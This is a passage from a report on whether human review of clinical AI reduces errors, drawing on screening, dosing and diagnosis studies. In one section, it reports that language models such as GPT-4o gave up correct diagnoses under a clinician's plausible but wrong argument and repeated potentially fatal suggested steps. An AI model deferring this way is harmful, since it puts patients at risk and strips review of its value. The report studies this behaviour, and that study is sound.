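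A reviewer who learns that the AI is usually right may instead override it less. If her introduced-error rate falls to 0.5 per cent while she still catches half the AI's errors, review breaks even at an AI error rate of about 1 per cent, so hers would still improve on the AI with the 2 per cent error rate. A hospital therefore has to measure both of the reviewer's rates again after a major update. This takes many cases, because 1,000 outputs from that AI contain only about 20 errors from which to estimate the correction rate.

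### Overruled recalls in breast screening

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to an AI's correct decisions when people can overrule them. In the British screening programme, two people read each mammogram, with arbitration where needed. The researchers, some of whom work for Google, replaced the second reader with Google's AI system. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed 45,602. Most of the women they left out had images the software could not process.

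The first reader's decision came from the original record. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every recall. When a centre's rules called for arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 examined the mammograms afresh. They then saw the AI's marks and the first reader's opinion, and decided together whether to recall the woman. The study's decisions did not affect anyone's care.

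Because the mammograms were several years old, the researchers knew which 723 women had developed cancer in the following 39 months. The programme had found 352 of these cancers at the original screening. Another 136 were interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings, and 235 were next-round cancers, which the programme found at the next visit three years later.

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls, of which 13 were for screen-detected cancers, 28 for interval cancers and 52 for next-round cancers. In the same group, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2 to 96.8 per cent among the 44,879 women without cancer. This cut false recalls by roughly 3,860, from about 5,300 to about 1,440.

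Human review of the AI accounts for only some of the 3,860 false recalls that arbitration removed. Before arbitration, the researchers counted a woman as recalled if either the AI or the first human reader wanted to recall her. The specificity of 88.2 per cent therefore reflects the first reader's false recalls as well as the AI's, and it is lower than the specificity of the AI alone. The AI made 3,124 false recalls, and the arbitrators overruled 2,307 of them. The other 1,550 or so of the 3,860 were women whom only the first reader had wanted to recall.

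Other figures in the study allow an estimate of a true AI-alone baseline. The AI marked at least one suspicious area for 94.3 per cent of the women with screen-detected cancers and 28.3 per cent of those with cancers found later, or about 437 women in total. The table compares that number with the result after the first reader and the arbitrators made their decisions.

| | AI alone | After human reading and arbitration |
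|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled (of 723) | about 437 | about 356 |
| Women without cancer recalled (of 44,879) | about 3,120 | about 1,440 |
| Total errors | about 3,410 | about 1,800 |

On these estimates, human involvement cut the error rate from 7.5 to 4.0 per cent. It corrected about 68 per cent of the AI's errors, nearly all of them false recalls. It made about 1.7 per cent of the AI's correct decisions wrong, by dismissing the 93 cancers and recalling some 620 healthy women whom the AI had cleared. At those two rates, human involvement would add as many errors as it corrected if the AI's error rate were about 2.4 per cent. This AI's error rate was three times that.

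The check did a great deal of good if every error counts the same. It spared about 1,700 healthy women a recall, but it also led to about 80 fewer recalls of women with cancer, or roughly one for every 21 healthy women spared. Hardly any of these lost recalls involved cancers that the programme found at the time. The AI had recalled about 105 of the women whose cancers appeared later, and the arbitrators overruled 80 of those recalls.

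### What the overruled recalls might have achieved

A recall leads to a diagnosis only if the follow-up tests find the cancer. For 84 of the 93 overruled cases, experts had recorded where the cancer was, or where it later appeared. In 36 of those 84, the AI had marked the wrong place. The clinic would have called these women back to investigate healthy tissue and might then have sent them home reassured, though the tests could still have found the cancer by chance.

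The AI marked only the cancer in 24 cases, and the cancer plus at least one harmless area in another 20. In the remaining four, the women had more than one cancer, and the AI found one and missed another. These 48 cases are the stronger candidates for an earlier diagnosis, but even among them, a cancer that surfaced up to three years later may have been too small for the tests to confirm. So 93 is an upper limit on the number of diagnoses that arbitrators prevented or delayed by overruling the AI.

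The wrongly placed marks also show a weakness in how studies count correct outputs. Warren and colleagues counted the AI as correct if it recalled a woman who had cancer, wherever it had placed its mark. By that standard, it detected 27 per cent of interval cancers and 29 per cent of next-round cancers. When they required the mark to be in the right place, the figures fell to 16 and 15 per cent. Under the first standard, an arbitrator who dismissed a mark on healthy tissue in a woman with cancer was counted as wrong, even though she had read the image correctly.

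The arbitrators may have dismissed correctly placed marks for several reasons. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms for comparison, against about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI. The software does not use earlier mammograms, and the arbitrators may have judged a spot harmless because it looked the same three years before. The AI also made more than twice as many stray marks on these 93 cases as on cancer cases in general (1.27 per case against 0.52), which may have made its correct marks less convincing. The readers saw boxes on the image but no score for how suspicious each one was.

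The arbitrators also had good reason to doubt what they saw. Of the 8,732 cases they judged across both arms of the study, 8,148 involved no cancer, and only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. Warren and colleagues suggest that feedback on actual outcomes, confidence scores and fewer stray marks would help readers recognise when the AI is right, but they tested none of these.

The study also compared reading by the AI and one person with ordinary reading by two people. Before arbitration, the AI and first reader together flagged about a third of the interval and next-round cancers, while two human readers flagged about one in seven. After arbitration, the figures fell to between 8 and 9 per cent with the AI and between 5 and 6 per cent without it. Arbitration removed most of the AI's apparent ability to find cancers early, but also the extra false alarms that came with it.

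Radiologists also dismiss each other's correct suspicions. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in the Norwegian screening programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. If either radiologist had a suspicion, the two discussed whether to recall the woman. They decided against recall in 30,242 examinations. Of these women, 117 had an interval cancer within two years and 277 had a cancer found at the next screening. Their odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times those of women whom both radiologists had initially cleared, and their odds of a cancer at the next screening were 2.8 times as high.

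A dismissed suspicion is therefore only a weak warning sign. About 1.3 per cent of the dismissed Norwegian examinations preceded a known cancer, compared with 15 per cent of the women recalled at the original screening who had one. Recalling every woman whose examination was dismissed would have meant more than 70 extra recalls for each cancer, and some of those cancers may have grown somewhere other than the suspicious spot. Among the AI recalls that the London arbitrators overruled, 3.9 per cent involved cancer, though over a longer follow-up.

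Martiniussen and colleagues conclude that personalised follow-up could help. For example, when readers have dismissed a suspicious finding, a clinic might repeat the mammogram after a year rather than order immediate tests or wait the usual interval. It could do the same when readers overrule an AI's recommendation to recall a woman. Some cancers missed through these overrides would then be found sooner, but more women would have extra mammograms, and nearly all of them would be healthy.

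### Changed decisions in an ear study

In the London study, the human check removed far more errors than it introduced. Data from Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, suggest the opposite. Their AI classifies a photograph of the eardrum as showing chronic otitis media (a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind it) or neither. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees at a hospital in Seoul diagnosed the same 100 photographs twice, first without the AI and then, three months later, in a new order with the AI's answer beside each one.

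In Yi and colleagues' study, the AI alone was right about 95 of the 100 photographs. Letting doctors make the final decision with its help raised the error rate from 5 to almost 10 per cent. Yi and colleagues present the AI's help as a clear success because it raised the doctors' accuracy from 64 to 90 per cent.

The study reports in unusual detail how the doctors' decisions changed. Each number in the table is a count of individual readings.

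| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 300 | 500 | 500 | 1,300 |
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Then adopted the AI's answer and was right | 48 | 152 | 179 | 379 |
| Then adopted the AI's answer and was wrong | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Rejected the AI's answer and was right | 11 | 14 | 8 | 33 |
| Rejected the AI's answer and was wrong | 15 | 16 | 40 | 71 |
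| Changed from right to wrong (all readings) | 15 | 11 | 20 | 46 |

The 71 wrong answers that doctors gave after rejecting the AI's diagnosis may not all be harmful overrides. A wrong answer counts as a harmful override only if the AI was right. Because there were three possible diagnoses, a doctor could reject a wrong diagnosis from the AI and choose another wrong one.

In 13 of the 46 changes from right to wrong, the doctor had at first correctly disagreed with the AI, so the AI was wrong. In those cases the check failed to correct the AI's error but did not create one. In the other 33, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's, and both were right. Three months later, with the correct answer on the screen, the doctor chose a wrong one. These 33 are harmful overrides. They are not among the 71, which include only cases where the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

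The full number follows from the totals. The AI was right about 95 photographs, which 13 doctors each read, so it gave a correct answer in 1,235 readings. The doctors' final answers were right in 1,171 readings. In 33 to 38 of these, the doctor corrected a wrong AI answer. The number is a range because the published figures do not show, for five corrected diagnoses, whether the doctor had first agreed with the AI. The doctors therefore kept 1,133 to 1,138 of the AI's correct answers and made the other 97 to 102 wrong. The same calculation works for each group.

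| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers corrected | 11 of 15 | 14–17 of 25 | 8–10 of 25 | 33–38 of 65 |
| Correct AI answers made wrong | 27 of 285 | 20–23 of 475 | 50–52 of 475 | 97–102 of 1,235 |

Overall, the doctors corrected a little over half of the AI's errors and made about 8 per cent of its correct answers wrong. At those rates, they would fix as many answers as they spoiled, and so break even, if the AI were wrong 12 or 13 per cent of the time, but its error rate was only 5 per cent. The professors were the best at catching the AI's mistakes, but they also rejected its advice most readily and spoiled a larger share of its correct answers than the senior residents, who came closest to breaking even. These comparisons are fragile because there were only three professors and all the AI's errors came from the same five photographs.

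The study also favours the AI because the same two otologists labelled the photographs used to train it and those used to test it. The AI was therefore scored against the judgement it had learned to reproduce, while a professor with a different but defensible view of a photograph was counted as wrong. The researchers also kept only the photographs on which the two otologists agreed, which removed the cases where a second opinion might have been most useful.

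The doctors typically spent three seconds on a photograph and had no patient in front of them. Yi and colleagues think the 33 reversals reflect ordinary variation in how a person reads the same image on different days, and they are probably right. Even so, the AI alone would have given the patient a correct diagnosis. If many harmful overrides are slips of this kind, asking doctors to confirm any diagnosis that differs from the AI's might prevent some of them.

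### Why radiologists misjudge the AI's advice

People sometimes hold on to a wrong opinion after seeing a correct one, and slips do not explain this. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied how 227 radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own reading of chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each abnormality was present, with and without the AI's prediction and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference standard.

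The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their answers towards it but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate. So the radiologists had useful information to add to the AI's predictions, and most of them could have benefited from those predictions, but they failed to combine the two.

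Agarwal and colleagues describe the failure with a model of how a person's belief changes. It uses log-odds, a way of writing probabilities in which independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

belief after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × belief from own reading

A radiologist who combined the information perfectly would give full weight to her own reading (*d* = 1) and to the AI's evidence (*b* = 1), counting as evidence from the AI only what it added to her reading. The researchers estimated that the radiologists gave their own reading almost full weight (*d* = 0.87) but gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have (*b* = 0.26).

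Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an abnormality, and the AI then gives a result that is nine times as common in patients who have it as in patients who don't. If this result is entirely new information, her estimate should rise to 50 per cent. With the estimated weights, and leaving aside the model's constant, it rises to only about 21 per cent. The radiologists in the experiment acted as if a false alarm were about half as bad as a missed abnormality, which means ordering follow-up whenever the chance exceeds one in three. This radiologist would therefore order none, and would overrule a correct warning if the abnormality is there.

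Radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60 per cent. The AI puts it at 30 per cent. She treats this as an independent opinion and raises her estimate, because 30 per cent is well above the average patient's risk. But her estimate already accounts for the shadow. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure for X-rays with such a shadow, she should have lowered her estimate instead.

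The researchers classified 21.5 per cent of assessments as ones where this mistake would push the radiologist the wrong way. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction increased the gap between her stated probability and the experts' verdict by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 53.8 per cent, she would move in the right direction but possibly too far, and the gap grew by 0.033. In the remaining 24.7 per cent, the gap shrank by 0.111. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly, which is why there was no average improvement.

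A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight gains less from it than she could, but this mistake cannot by itself make her worse than she would be without it. She can still do worse than the AI alone. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than the radiologists did with its help. When it was unsure, the radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best without seeing its prediction.

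From this, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's output, and give few to a radiologist with the AI's help. This resembles having a reviewer check only flagged cases, except that she wouldn't see the AI's output. They also find that many more cases should go to radiologists with the AI's help if they learned to combine the information correctly.

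Open distrust does not seem to be the cause, since only 16 per cent of the radiologists said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. The estimates are based on an academic system published in 2019 that showed its predictions as probabilities, and radiologists may weigh a newer system's advice differently. The ear doctors, who saw a diagnosis rather than a probability, adopted the AI's answer in 79 per cent of the cases where they disagreed with it.

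### Departures from warfarin-dosing algorithms

Warfarin dosing offers evidence from routine care over a much longer period. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding. Clinicians adjust the dose to keep a blood test result, the international normalised ratio (INR), between 2 and 3 for most patients. Simple algorithms have long suggested these adjustments, and clinicians can accept or change them. The next blood test measures the result without relying on anyone's opinion.

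*Computer aided warfarin dosing in the Swedish national quality registry AuriculA* (2013) covers 53,779 patients at 125 centres. The algorithm suggested keeping the weekly dose the same or raising or lowering it by 5, 10 or 15 per cent. When clinicians accepted the suggestion, the next INR was more often within the target range, and closer to its middle, than when they changed it. When the algorithm used three earlier test results, accepted doses did better than changed ones for six of the seven possible suggestions and equally well for the other.

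This may not be evidence of harmful overrides on a large scale, because clinicians do not choose at random which suggestions to change. They are more likely to step in when a patient has an infection, has started a new drug or has missed some tablets. Such a patient's INR would probably be erratic on any dose. The changed doses could therefore have worse results even if every change was an improvement. Nobody knows what the INR would have been on the dose that the algorithm suggested. As with computer alerts, the number of overrides does not show whether they were harmful.

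A comparison of accepted and changed doses is partly a comparison of healthier and sicker patients. In *Warfarin Dosing Algorithms and the Need for Human Intervention*, Kasner, Wang and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,015 people in a trial in which algorithms set the doses and the treating clinicians did not know them. A clinician with a concern had to ask a medical monitor to approve an exception. Even under these rules, 16 per cent of the patients needed at least one exception, and patients with heart failure had about twice the odds of needing one.

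Comparing whole clinics avoids some of this problem, since an unstable patient has less effect on a clinic's overall record. *Variation in warfarin dose adjustment practice* (2012) used data on 6,022 patients with an irregular heartbeat at 912 centres in 44 countries. For each 10 per cent increase in the share of a centre's doses that agreed with a simple algorithm, patients' time in the target range rose by about 6 per cent. The combined rate of strokes, other clots and major bleeds fell by 8 per cent, although the margin of error just reached zero effect.

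The researchers could not tell whether clinicians had used the algorithm at all, so these departures may not have been overrides. Centres that dose consistently may also be better at reminding patients about tests or noticing drug interactions. A later analysis, *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, links each 10 per cent increase in agreement with a machine-learning algorithm to 11 per cent fewer strokes, clots and major bleeds, and the same increase in agreement with a benchmark algorithm to 10 per cent fewer. Agreement with either algorithm predicts nearly the same benefit, so part of that benefit may come from other things that consistent centres do well.

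*Personalised Warfarin Dosing in Children Post-cardiac Surgery*, a small study, compared periods when a computer model recommended the doses with periods when doctors chose them. In the 26 children already established on warfarin, doctors overrode only 22 of the model's 571 recommendations. The children spent 85.5 per cent of the time in the target range with the model and 80.2 per cent with doctors alone, a difference that chance could explain. After the researchers excluded five children whose treatment had been interrupted, the difference grew and became statistically significant. Because doctors overrode so few recommendations, the study provides more evidence about the model than about the doctors' changes to its doses.

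A randomized trial could separate the effect of an override from the effect of the patient's condition. Whenever a clinician wanted to make a small change to the algorithm's suggested dose, and both doses were safe, the trial would randomly assign the patient one of them. The patients' next blood tests would then show whether the clinicians or the algorithm had come closer to the right dose when they disagreed.

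## Edits and corrections that lead to new errors

A clinician who changes a warfarin dose replaces one number with another, and the next blood test shows the result. Newer AI systems often produce something longer, such as a medical note, a treatment plan or a message to a patient. A reviewer who finds a mistake can rewrite one line and keep the rest. Some systems also work on the same patient's case for days, so the reviewer can tell the AI what was wrong and let it continue.

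Unlike a yes-or-no override, a single edit to an AI's plan can correct one error and introduce another. Suppose the plan leaves out a blood thinner that the patient needs. The doctor adds the drug but, to shorten the plan, deletes a line asking for a kidney test that the patient also needs. A researcher who looks only at the blood thinner will count the edit as a success. Instructions to an AI also differ from overrides, because they stay in the material the AI works from and can affect later decisions. The AI may still be following Monday's instruction on Wednesday, after new test results have made it wrong.

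### Four kinds of feedback after a first error

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after a correction. The study used 300 past cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese hospital, 96 from an American one and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. Each case was replayed in steps, which for the hospital patients were days with new results. At each step, an AI system received only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions. It had to recommend tests and treatment and decide where the patient should go next. Seven systems handled the Chinese cases and four the others.

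In the Chinese cases, 55.2 per cent of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. A reviewer who checked only the final diagnosis would have found nothing to correct in those runs.

To study corrections, the researchers found the first serious error in each run, using a separate AI model as the judge. They froze the case at that point and continued it in four ways, so that each continuation began with the same history and the same error. They differed only in the feedback that the AI received:

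- no feedback
- a bare rejection, telling the AI that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider
- a structured correction, giving the problem, the right action and the reason for it
- the same correction written as ordinary prose

The AI then made its decisions at the next two steps. For a sample of 150 errors, three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated every continuation without being told which feedback preceded it. They recorded whether the original error was gone at the next step, and whether a new, unrelated problem serious enough to cause moderate or severe harm appeared at either step.

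| Feedback | Original error resolved (%) | New potentially unsafe problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Bare rejection | 24.8 | 19.7 |
| Structured correction | 73.6 | 30.2 |

Bare rejection had almost no effect. The AI systems resolved about as many errors with no feedback, perhaps because the next day's results helped them find the right answer. A "reject" button that sends the case back to the AI may therefore be close to useless. This result doesn't apply if the doctor makes the decision herself after rejecting an output. The correction written as prose worked as well as the structured one, resolving 72.6 per cent of errors, so the content mattered rather than the format.

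The structured correction's success rate depends on how much of what happens next is counted. The correction resolved about 74 of every 100 errors. In 56 of every 100, the AI's next decision as a whole was also defensible and free of serious potential harm, and 40 still counted as safe recoveries after the second step. In 21 of the 74 resolved cases, the AI then introduced a new potentially unsafe problem.

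Correcting the AI was still better than giving it no feedback. The structured correction resolved about 50 more errors per 100 and was followed by about 14 more new problems. The count of new problems leaves out the danger patients would still have faced from original errors the AI did not resolve. Chen and colleagues estimate that structured correction increased the rate of new problems by 10.5 percentage points over bare rejection, but the margin of error runs from 1.9 to 19.1.

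The researchers suspect that corrections go out of date. For example, an AI told to treat chest pain as a possible heart attack might continue the treatment after tests have ruled one out. In support of this, claims that the latest evidence did not justify made up 21 per cent of the new problems after a structured correction and 13 per cent after a bare rejection. Using the rates in the table, that is roughly 6 cases per 100 against 3. Even if the correction caused every additional unsupported claim, outdated corrections would account for at most about a third of the extra problems. The researchers have not traced the source of the rest.

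### How far to trust the harm ratings

No patient received any of this care, so "harm" here means what annotators thought could happen if someone followed the AI's decision. The replay may also make corrections look worse than they are, because if a corrected AI ordered a scan that the patient's real doctors had not ordered, it had to continue without the result.

An AI model, not a clinician, drafted the corrections from the evidence available at the time of the error and the AI judge's description of the error. The annotators rated 72 per cent of the corrections clinically valid and thought that 9 per cent introduced a new risk. Doctors might write better corrections if they had examined the patient, or worse ones if they were hurried. The experiment therefore measures how AI systems respond to corrections, not how often human reviewers introduce errors.

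The clinical raters confirmed only 84 of the 150 supposed errors. In the other 66 cases, the AI may have received a correction for an acceptable decision. But these doubtful corrections don't seem to explain the new problems. Among the 84 confirmed errors, new problems were 11 percentage points more common after a structured correction than after a bare rejection, almost the same difference as in the full sample.

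A bigger weakness is that clinicians disagree about what counts as harmful. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and the researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The annotators agreed only weakly about whether the AI had made an error at all (0.28) and even less about whether moderate or severe harm could follow (0.16). Their agreement about whether a decision was unacceptable was close to chance (0.04). In the main study, the widest disagreements were settled by senior physicians who had co-written the paper but did not know which feedback the AI had received.

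Random disagreement of this kind would affect all four continuations, so it is more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one. But the 30.2 per cent figure depends heavily on who did the rating. When the AI judge rated a larger set of errors from the Chinese hospital, it found new problems after 45.1 per cent of structured corrections. On the teaching cases, it found new problems after 68.2 per cent of structured corrections and 67.9 per cent of errors that received no feedback, which would mean that correction added no risk there. The clinicians' ratings are the better guide, because the AI judge rated about twice as many decisions unsafe as they did.

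### Doctors' edits in simulated consultations

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrailed AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or personal advice. After the interview, it writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A supervising doctor reads these alongside the conversation and edits them where she thinks necessary. She then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

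Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went to the AI, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all working under the same restrictions. The 20 supervising doctors did not know whether an AI or a person had written each draft. A separate group of doctors then rated the original and edited notes and messages, using the scenario's correct answer as a reference.

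The supervisors accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios, and they edited often. In half of the scenarios they saw a clinically significant reason to change the AI's plan, and in 55 per cent they saw no such reason to change its message to the patient. Many edits added a test, raised the level of care or shortened the text. Others removed false details. In one note, the AI missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that supervisors consistently corrected such inventions and omissions.

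The edits produced no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans. The study's percentages imply that, across 60 scenarios, editing improved the AI's diagnoses in 4, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. Editing improved 12 of the 60 sets of diagnoses from early-career doctors and 10 of the 60 from nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Edits to the AI's plans tended to worsen the choice of tests but improve the arrangements for follow-up.

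Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. One is regression towards the mean. An unusually high score is partly luck, so a second score tends to be lower even if nothing important has changed. The AI's drafts started with the highest scores, so their scores would be expected to drop the most. The supervisors also had no training in the task and could not contact the patient with questions. They may also have been writing for different readers, since a medical note has to serve the patient, the next clinician and the billing office. An edit that helps one reader may look pointless to a rater who has another in mind.

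The researchers also doubt the rating instruments. They cite an emergency department where raters using an established quality scale no longer agreed with one another after scribes began writing the notes. Raters may have learned to treat brevity as a sign of a good note, for example, and that rule could fail when an AI can write at length without effort. Ratings may also fail to reflect the value of an added warning about when to seek urgent help.

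These doubts are reasonable, but they don't easily explain the whole result, because the same raters, using the same scales, found that editing tended to improve the diagnoses written by people. A simpler explanation is that the AI's diagnoses were already better than those written by people, so the supervisors had less to fix. The raters also judged that the supervisors had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3 per cent of cases.

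Supervision took about 60 per cent as long as a full text consultation by a doctor had taken in an earlier AMIE study. It took slightly longer for the AI's cases than for those prepared by people, probably because the AI's notes were longer. Vedadi and colleagues present this as a saving of about 40 per cent of the doctor's time, which is fair if the alternative is a doctor conducting the whole consultation. Compared with AI alone, all of the supervisor's time is additional, and in this study supervision did not measurably improve diagnosis.

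OpenAI reported a similar pattern in 2025 with HealthBench, a test that scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. The company gave physicians answers from its models and asked them to write the best reply they could. The physicians improved on answers from the 2024 models but, on average, not on those from the April 2025 models. Physicians do not normally write chatbot replies, and HealthBench answers earn marks for each useful point they cover, so a physician who cuts a long answer to make it clearer may lose marks. Still, the comparison suggests that even if edits improved an old system's drafts, a hospital should not assume that similar edits will improve a new one's.

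### When the AI follows a mistaken clinician

A doctor who edits a note decides what the final version says. If she instructs the AI instead, the result also depends on how the AI responds to her. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this response in 21 versions of eight language models, using 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

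Each model analysed the case alone, then again after reading a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and proposed next steps, which the researchers had prepared for the experiment. The second time, it was told to do its own analysis. When the input was expert and included the right diagnosis, the share of AI answers listing it rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, although part of this gain was probably copying. When the input was misleading and omitted the right diagnosis, the share fell by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lost 29.8 points, while two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

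The clinician's misleading input also proposed next steps that could hurt the patient. Each model answered every case 20 times. On average, 32.1 per cent of the proposed steps that expert raters thought could lead to death appeared in at least one of a model's 20 answers. Some might have appeared without the clinician's input. The overlap between the model's answers and the harmful suggestions barely rose for Gemini 3 Pro once the suggestions were included, but it rose by about a third for GPT-4o.

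Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 answers reduced the figure for potentially fatal steps from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent. The same filter removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that expert clinicians had proposed.

Lopez and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a human check. The AI chose a diagnosis, and a scripted clinician then argued for a different one. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it changed its answer every time. But when GPT-4o was right and the clinician made a plausible case for a wrong diagnosis, it gave up the correct answer 97 per cent of the time. GPT-5, set to reason before answering, accepted only about 27 per cent of the good corrections and about 6 or 7 per cent of the bad ones.

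The error formula from the previous section can include this behaviour. Let *g* be the share of right corrections that the AI adopts and *h* the share of wrong ones. Then:

error rate after review = a(1 − cg) + (1 − a)ih

As before, *a* is the AI error rate. The reviewer points out a share *c* of the AI's errors and wrongly challenges a share *i* of its correct outputs. The table below shows the errors left among 1,000 patients for the invented reviewer from the earlier section, with *c* at 50 per cent and *i* at 2 per cent.

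| | AI wrong in 10 per cent of cases | AI wrong in 2 per cent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 20 |
| AI that gives way as often as GPT-4o | 67 | 29 |
| AI that gives way as often as GPT-5 with reasoning | 88 | 19 |

An AI that tends to keep its answer when corrected wastes most of the reviewer's good corrections if it is often wrong. But it also blocks her bad corrections, so if the AI is rarely wrong, a check that would have added errors becomes roughly neutral. These figures illustrate the trade-off but can't predict results in a clinic, because the scripted clinician always had a supporting argument ready and the researchers included only runs in which the right diagnosis was already on the AI's list. A real doctor could also overrule the AI if it didn't accept a correction, and the patient would then get the doctor's decision, right or wrong.

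The wording of the clinician's input affected the models' answers. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning and tested it on three models, including GPT-5. The models listed the right diagnosis about as often as they had without the misleading input, or more often, and still benefited from expert input. However, the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions, and a reviewer who is confident but mistaken would have no reason to include it.

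For models that defer easily to clinicians, the researchers recommend getting the AI's independent answer before the clinician shares her own. In a human check, the AI already answers first on the initial decision. For later decisions about the same patient, the AI's input includes the reviewer's earlier corrections, so a hospital would have to request a new analysis without them to get an independent answer.

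### What a study of editing has to record

To find out whether edits help, a researcher needs a saved copy of the AI's original output to compare with the edited version, and the evidence available at the time. The data should also include outputs that reviewers send unedited, or the study will miss any errors in them. Each change within an edit should be recorded separately. If a doctor adds a missing drug and deletes a necessary test, a single score for the whole note may show no difference, even though the edit fixed one error and introduced another.

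Raters who took no part in the editing should score both versions without knowing which is which. This is hard to hide when the AI's text is much longer than a doctor's, so the raters should answer narrow questions, such as whether the patient would receive a drug that is unsafe for her. At least two people should rate each case, and the study should report how often they agreed. If they agree as rarely as Chen and colleagues' pilot annotators did, the study may find no improvement only because the ratings were too noisy to detect one.

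When the AI continues to work on the case, the researcher also has to record its later decisions and compare them with a continuation without the correction. Otherwise, every later mistake would look like a result of the correction, although Chen and colleagues found new problems in 16 per cent of cases with no feedback. Their follow-up of two further steps is probably too short for a patient who stays in hospital for a week. A longer follow-up could show more harm from outdated instructions, or that the AI drops them as new results arrive.

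## Delay while a decision waits for approval

A patient waits while an AI's plan sits in the reviewer's list, and then while the reviewer edits it or approves it unchanged. If the plan was already correct, the patient gains nothing from the wait. A hospital can measure the wait from its computer logs, but a long wait does not prove that anyone came to harm.

### Where the time goes

The delay has three parts. The AI's output waits until a reviewer opens the case, and then the reviewer takes time to assess it. If she disagrees with the AI, someone may also have to repeat a test or ask a colleague to resolve the disagreement. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the first part but do little for a case on which two doctors disagree. A hospital therefore needs to time each part separately, which requires recording five events.

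| Event to record | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|
| AI output is ready | |
| Reviewer opens the case | Waiting for a reviewer |
| Reviewer records her decision | Reviewing |
| Hospital releases the final decision | Resolving disagreement |
| Staff act on the decision | Other causes, such as waiting for a bed |

The last event lets researchers exclude any time that the patient would have waited anyway.

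Delays measured from computer logs can be wrong. If a reviewer opens a case and then leaves to see another patient, the log will count the time away as review time. A case that nobody opens has no timestamp for the start of review, so a program that calculates average waits may drop it. That would remove the worst delays from the results, so a study should count unopened cases and report how long they have been waiting.

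The median, the usual summary of waiting times, doesn't show how long the worst delays are. Suppose doctors need a certain result within an hour. One hospital releases 90 of every 100 results in 10 minutes and the other 10 in four hours. A second hospital releases every result in 20 minutes. The first hospital has the shorter median, but 10 of every 100 patients there wait three hours too long. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 per cent of results are released, does reflect these delays, because it is four hours at the first hospital and 20 minutes at the second.

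A study should also report the share of cases that miss a clinical deadline, which here is 10 per cent against none. The deadline should reflect how soon treatment has to start. If a hospital sets the deadline by how long its reviews usually take, slow reviews will count as on time.

### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose one reviewer takes five minutes per case on average, so she can clear 12 an hour. Cases arrive at random, and she opens them in order of arrival. The simplest model in queueing theory also assumes that she works without breaks, that most reviews are short but a few are long (an exponential distribution), and that the queue has been running long enough to settle down. The average time from the output being ready to the end of the review is then:

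average total time in hours = 1 / (cases she can clear per hour − cases arriving per hour)

With 10 arrivals an hour, this is 1 / (12 − 10), or half an hour. With 11, it is a full hour.

| | 10 arrivals an hour | 11 arrivals an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average total time | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Average wait before she opens the case | 25 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Median total time | 21 minutes | 42 minutes |
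| 95th percentile | 90 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Share taking over an hour | 14 per cent | 37 per cent |

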